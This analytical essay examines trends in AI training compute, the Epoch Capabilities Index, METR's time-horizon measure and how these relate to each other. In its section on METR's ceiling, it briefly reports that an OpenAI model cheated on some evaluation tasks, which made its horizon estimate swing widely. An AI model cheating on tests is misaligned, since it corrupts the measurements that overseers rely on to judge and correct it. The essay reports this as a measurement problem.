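Amodei and Hernandez did not predict that the trend would last until 2025, so its failure doesn't contradict what they wrote. It does count against long extrapolations of their line, and against Brockman's expectation in June 2018 that the trend would continue at the same rate for five more years. GPT-4 was released three months before that period ended and used about 1/4,300 of the compute that the trend implied.

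The slower rate did much better. The 2024 Epoch AI analysis recommended summarising recent growth as 4x to 5x a year and showed that growth at this rate from GPT-3 roughly reproduced GPT-4's compute. Its researchers had already seen GPT-4, so this was not a real test. Grok 4 is a better test because it appeared more than a year after their data ended, and its estimated compute lies within the range that the same rates imply.

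Forecasting would have been harder in 2020. From the data available before GPT-3, Epoch AI calculated growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at these rates gives between 1.2 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^27 FLOP for July 2025. The range includes the estimate for Grok 4, but its upper end is about 50 times its lower end.

The slow trend that Sevilla and colleagues found for large-scale systems would instead have underestimated compute. Doubling every 9.9 months from GPT-3 gives only 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP by July 2025, about 22 times too little. OpenAI had already used nearly that much to train GPT-4 by March 2023. The apparent slowdown was therefore partly temporary, or partly a result of how the researchers had defined large-scale systems.

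### Missing figures for the newest models

Epoch AI's growth rate is a better basis for forecasts than the original trendline, but it has become harder to keep up to date. Both of OpenAI's estimation methods depend on details that developers publish. Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, is one of the best-documented recent models. It has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

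6 × 70 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Meta also reported 1.72 million hours of GPU time. With a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second and an assumed utilization of 40%, this gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, within 10% of the other estimate. If a company publishes neither set of figures, researchers can't use either method to estimate compute.

Many leading companies no longer publish the details used to estimate training compute. Epoch AI's list of notable models with compute estimates extends to September 2025 but has no entry for OpenAI's o1, o3 or GPT-5, or for Google's Gemini 2.5. The three largest models on the list are xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, so the top of the curve depends heavily on what outsiders can learn about xAI.

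Epoch AI bases its compute estimates for some models on leaked information or benchmark scores. The estimates based on benchmark scores cannot provide independent evidence that more compute leads to better performance, because researchers inferred the compute from the model's performance.

Developers also use compute differently in the newest models. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about six months earlier. Yet Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a major leap over GPT-4 on benchmarks, comparable to GPT-4's advance over its predecessor. A forecaster who saw training compute fall between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 could easily mistake that for a slowdown in progress.

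One reason for this change is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it according to how well it did. Developers use it to train reasoning models after the initial training on text. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made its reasoning model R1 from an existing model, V3. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 including V3's training. R1 therefore needed only about 18% more compute, or just over one month's growth at the current rate. But it matched the performance of OpenAI's o1, which V3 had not been designed to do.

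Companies then rapidly increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports that in early 2025, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic said they could sustain that pace for at most one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's totals in principle include reinforcement learning, but an estimate based on a model's size and the amount of text it learned from would miss it, and the error would grow as reinforcement learning took a larger share of training compute.

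The series excludes the compute a model uses after training. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens for an answer instead of 500 uses about 20 times as much compute on that answer, but its training compute stays the same. The series also excludes experiments, because it counts only the run that produces the final model. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. A company can therefore increase its total compute, and improve its models, without a larger final run.

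Epoch AI's publications differ on how long the present rate can last. *Trends in AI* forecasts that growth in compute, costs and chip performance will continue through 2030. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will probably slow soon, because larger projects take longer to complete and investors who are unsure of their returns will prefer to expand in steps. Chip supply also suggests a slowdown. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, compared with about 5x a year for frontier training compute. If both rates continued, the largest training run would need double the share of newly sold computing power each year.

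Published estimates do not yet show whether a slowdown has begun. In September 2026 Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, more than 14 months after the model's release, though parts of the summary were out of date. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would have produced a run of about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* projected that a single computing site planned for 2026, with 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, could train a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If the site was built as planned, a developer could have stayed on the 5x trend without outsiders being able to confirm it.

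## Can many benchmarks be combined into one measure of capability?

Two newer series try to measure what AI systems can do on a single scale, which neither training compute nor separate benchmarks provide. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Both adapt a method psychologists developed for testing people, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues had doubted that such methods would work for machines.

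### Item response theory

Item response theory assumes that every test-taker has an ability and every question, or item, has a difficulty, and it places the two on the same scale. In the common two-parameter version:

probability of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates test-takers just above that difficulty from those just below. A test-taker whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly if a is 1, and a 95% chance if a is 3. If their ability is one unit below, the chances are 27% and 5%.

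The curve has the same shape as the one in the Elo system for chess, with the question in place of the opponent. Two players who have never met can be compared if they have played some of the same people, and so can two AI systems that have answered some of the same questions.

A raw percentage gives every question the same weight, while item response theory gives more weight to questions that better separate strong systems from weak ones. If weak and strong systems answer a question correctly equally often, its discrimination is close to zero and it hardly affects any system's estimated ability. If strong systems fail it more often than weak ones, the answer key may be wrong.

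Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, whose benchmark metrics Gruetzemacher also thought promising, applied the theory to AI in 2018. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists their work among several such attempts and explains that none produced a long historical series because the theory requires data on which questions each system got right. For many benchmarks, only the overall score is available.

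### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Anson Ho and his co-authors therefore applied nearly the same formula to whole benchmarks:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Models far below that level score about 0% and models far above it score about 100%, so a benchmark can only distinguish models in between.

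The paper estimates GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. The table shows what the formula predicts for them on two invented benchmarks.

| Model | Easy benchmark (difficulty 1, slope 2) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 2.5, slope 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | σ(2 × 0.60) = 77% | σ(4 × −0.90) = 3% |
| GPT-5 | σ(2 × 1.65) = 96% | σ(4 × 0.15) = 65% |

The same difference in capability produces a gap of 19 points on the easy benchmark and 62 points on the hard one. In practice the researchers know only the scores, so a program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them.

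Models tested on benchmarks from both periods connect old models to new ones. Suppose the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. A later model scores 88% on the same benchmark, so its capability is 2. It also scores 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. The newest model is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 4, which puts it 4 units ahead of the oldest model even though the two have no benchmark in common.

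The connection is weaker if the linking model is close to a benchmark's ceiling. If the linking model had scored 95% on the easy benchmark instead of 88%, the newest model's estimated capability would be almost one unit higher. Such errors are less serious when many results overlap. Ho and his co-authors used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations, and excluded any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

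The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The paper fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

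Ho and his co-authors acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model, but their capability estimate predicts benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with results for more than 40 models, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. The estimated rate of progress also doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks. Across 100 fits that each left out a random set of benchmarks, the median gain at the frontier was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set.

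They also checked whether developers had inflated the results by tuning models to well-known tests. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that leading laboratories report than on benchmarks they don't. This gap equals less than three months of progress and could easily be due to chance. But the check covers only two groups of recent benchmarks, and it cannot detect tuning that raises scores on both.

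### The frontier since GPT-4

The table, drawn from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, shows selected models that had the highest score when they appeared. The data do not include GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
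| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The top score hardly changed in the year after GPT-4, then rose by about 36 points in the next two and a quarter years. In an analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the frontier. In the best fit, growth increases from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. The lines are fitted to only 17 models, so growth after the change could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times as fast as before, and the change could fall anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

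The bend comes five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, but Epoch AI still connects the acceleration with them. The date may be early because the two fitted lines had to meet. If capability jumped in September 2024, connected lines could only approximate the jump by bending earlier.

The September 2026 analysis allows for a jump by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. Frontier reasoning models gained 14 points a year, while the others gained 6, and the reasoning line starts nearly 5 points higher. A forecaster who predicts another such jump needs a reason to expect a similar change in method.

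Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the acceleration more strictly, by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Progress had not accelerated on the fourth, an index built from WeirdML, in which models write machine learning programs with only five attempts and no outside tools.

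That exception limits how far the finding applies. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers. These subjects are well suited to reinforcement learning, which developers were expanding at the time. Progress may not have accelerated on work that is harder to check, but WeirdML is weak evidence for this because its results cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

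The index's trend has also predicted a later frontier score fairly closely, though over less than a year. The rate of 0.55 units a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is based on models released up to November 2025, and corresponds to about 13 points a year on the public scale. At that rate the frontier would have risen from GPT-5's 150 to about 161 by June 2026, close to the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored. The paper also reports that a straight line drawn in September 2024 would have underestimated progress over the following year.

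### What the index cannot show

Only the differences between scores on the ECI scale have meaning. GPT-5's score is 19% higher than GPT-4's, but it would be 91% higher if Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150. Nobody can deduce from a score of 170 which jobs a model could do.

The straightness of the trend depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve. Ho and his co-authors tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about equally well. The two curves treat results near the ceiling differently, as accuracy and the logarithm of the error rate did for ImageNet, so they may space the best models differently.

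Old scores change whenever Epoch AI adds results and refits the model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) announced that the index would include seven more benchmarks. The next table compares scores from the analysis that ended in December 2025 with those from September 2026.

| Model | Earlier score | September 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 |
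| Cerebras-GPT-13B | 72.9 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |

Frontier scores moved by about a point, enough for GPT-5.2 to overtake Gemini 3 Pro. Some weaker models moved much further. Part of the change may be because the earlier analysis included models from before 2023, which Epoch AI normally leaves out. In any case, forecasters should save the data behind their forecasts, because the published scores for past models may be different a year later.

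The index has the same flaws as the benchmarks it combines, and it also depends on how people divide them. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves nearly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. The EFF notebook's 58 Atari metrics would have caused the same problem. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because most models still score near zero on them and those scores provide little information for the estimate.

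Its standard series also begins only in 2023, so it doesn't cover the years of the Amodei-Hernandez trendline. Epoch AI extended one analysis back to December 2021 by accepting models with fewer results, but went no further because it had only two data points for 2019 and 2020.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, based on benchmarks it has not fully described. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in spring 2026, represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version. But outside estimates of the model's score on Epoch AI's version put it roughly on the existing trend.

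Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more programming and long tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of the scale in Epoch AI's version. This difference would favour Anthropic's models. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry found in May 2026 that Claude models do better on software engineering, and worse on mathematics, than their general ECI implies. The same model can therefore be ahead of the trend or on it, depending on the mix of tests.

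Some of the disagreement may come from a scaling mistake. Todd was told that Anthropic had set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, whereas Epoch AI sets the June version at 130. The October version scores 134.3 on Epoch AI's scale. If Anthropic also kept GPT-5 at 150, it stretched a gap of 15.7 points to 20, which would make every gain above GPT-5 look 27% larger than it does on Epoch AI's scale.

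A reader of Todd's post raised the more basic objection that the outside estimate for Mythos isn't a second measurement, because it was made by converting Anthropic's own figures to Epoch AI's scale. The estimate does allow a comparison with other companies' models, and Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind before and may simply have caught up.

### METR's time horizon

METR's measure avoids the arbitrary scale by using human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from choosing which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about 3 seconds, to projects of up to 30 hours. Converting a data file to another format takes about an hour, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

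To time the tasks, the researchers collected over 800 attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours. They estimated the times for 21 tasks that nobody had attempted. For the other tasks, length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. People failed almost half of their attempts at the longer tasks, so these lengths may understate how long the work would take if everyone had to finish.

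Kwa and colleagues then gave each model about eight attempts at every task and fitted a curve to its results:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes people, and the fit determines h and β for each model. When t equals h, the model's probability of success is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon. The formula closely resembles the one used in item response theory, except that task difficulty comes from human times instead of the models' results.

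For example, a model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.86 succeeds at about 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can work reliably for an hour, or that it takes an hour to finish a task.

The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

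Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually hard or easy set of tasks shifts all the horizons together. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the growth rate would stay the same and any forecast date would be about 1.9 years later.

The main doubt is whether the trend applies to real work. METR scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The rate also depends on the tasks, even within programming. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, twice as fast as on METR's own tasks over a similar period.

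METR's time horizons also depend on whose time is measured. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained it. The models' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A task that takes a contractor an hour might take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes, so a model with a one-hour horizon would save an experienced employee much less than an hour.

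### The 2026 revision and the ceiling

METR revised the measure in January 2026 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, according to the online post *METR Time Horizons*. The table compares METR's growth estimates.

| Estimate | Models released | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4x |
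| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17x |

The post summarises recent growth as tenfold a year, which falls between the last two rows. Another post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, removed a random fifth of the data points thousands of times and concluded that two connected lines fit the series better than one. It could not rule out that METR's methods caused the change, and found the ECI's history too short to settle the question.

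That possibility is worth taking seriously, because the revision changed the measured growth between models that had already been released. In Epoch AI's copy of the earlier data, GPT-4's horizon is 5.4 minutes and GPT-5's is 137 minutes, a 26-fold increase. In METR's January 2026 revision, the horizons are 3.5 and 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase. A further correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which removes only part of the difference.

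The choice of success rate also matters more than it used to. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at a 50% success rate and one hour at 80%. Even with METR's corrected 50% figure of about 12 hours, the gap is much wider than the four to six times in the 2025 paper. Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50%, and on it or slightly below at 80%. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed the two measures diverging but did not agree on why. The 80% horizon is more relevant for work where mistakes are expensive or hard to notice.

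METR has also begun to run out of long tasks. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and according to the website Globaia, the series had reached about 17 hours by April 2026. With few tasks longer than that, a model may succeed at nearly everything in the set. The point where it would fail half the time then lies beyond the data, and a few results can change the estimate a lot.

METR's estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than a year of growth at the rate since 2024. The time horizon has therefore saturated too, even though it is measured in human time, which has no upper limit.

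Longer tasks could raise the ceiling, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. METR and Epoch AI have built MirrorCode, in which models can spend weeks rebuilding existing programs from scratch. By July 2026 the best model already scored 56%. According to Globaia, METR estimated in a report of 5 November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR took the benchmark trend there from Anthropic's version of the ECI, including results from unreleased models, and acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it would like.

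### Capability and compute since 2024

The ECI and the time horizon can be compared because they are closely related. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for some of METR's models, then tested it on others:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. By this formula, a gain of 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points, doubles the horizon. Steady growth on the ECI therefore means exponential growth in the horizon, just as steady Elo gains mean exponential growth in the odds of winning. At the frontier's growth rate of 0.55 units a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

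Both series show faster progress from 2024, but the size of the increase differs. In the analysis of data up to December 2025, the growth rate rose by about 90% on the ECI from April 2024, and by 40% on METR's measure from October 2024. In METR's revised data, horizons double more than twice as fast after 2024 as over the whole series. Both measures rely heavily on programming, so their agreement is weaker evidence of faster progress than agreement between two unrelated measures would be.

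Training compute shows no such change. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run grew about 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and 3.9x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. The next table lists individual models' training compute and capability. The ECI scores are from September 2026, and the time horizons are from METR's data before the 2026 revision.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | 50% horizon |
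|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.2 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 130.0 | 19 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 141.8 | 56 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 146.9 | 110 minutes |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.7 | 42 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | 137 minutes |
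| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.1 | 54 minutes |

GPT-5 used about three times as much compute as GPT-4. Growth of 5x a year would have meant nearly 50 times as much. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is rough, but its upper limit is less than 10 times GPT-4's compute. Grok 4 used about eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower on both measures. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used a fifth of GPT-4's compute and had a horizon ten times as long.

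A rough calculation shows how much faster compute would have had to grow to explain the acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also finds a bend in April 2024, where growth rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. With the paper's average for how strongly capability responds to compute, the extra 0.337 units require this much additional growth each year:

exp(0.337 / 0.168) ≈ 7.4

Training compute would have had to grow about 37x a year, up from about 5x. The response to compute is very uncertain, but the values for the paper's three model families still give 27x to 83x a year. All estimates of recent compute growth are far below this range.

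Compute may still have mattered. Epoch AI points to several changes in the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and much more computation for each answer, which measures of training compute leave out. A broader measure of compute might have risen faster in 2024, but no published series combines the compute used for training, experiments and running models in a way that would show this.

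The evidence is also better for 2024 and 2025 than for 2026, because most of the newest models have no published compute figures. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which Todd takes as a sign that it is about five times as large. If so, an unusually big training run may explain much of its lead. Later models would then return to the slower trend unless Anthropic could keep increasing compute at the same pace.
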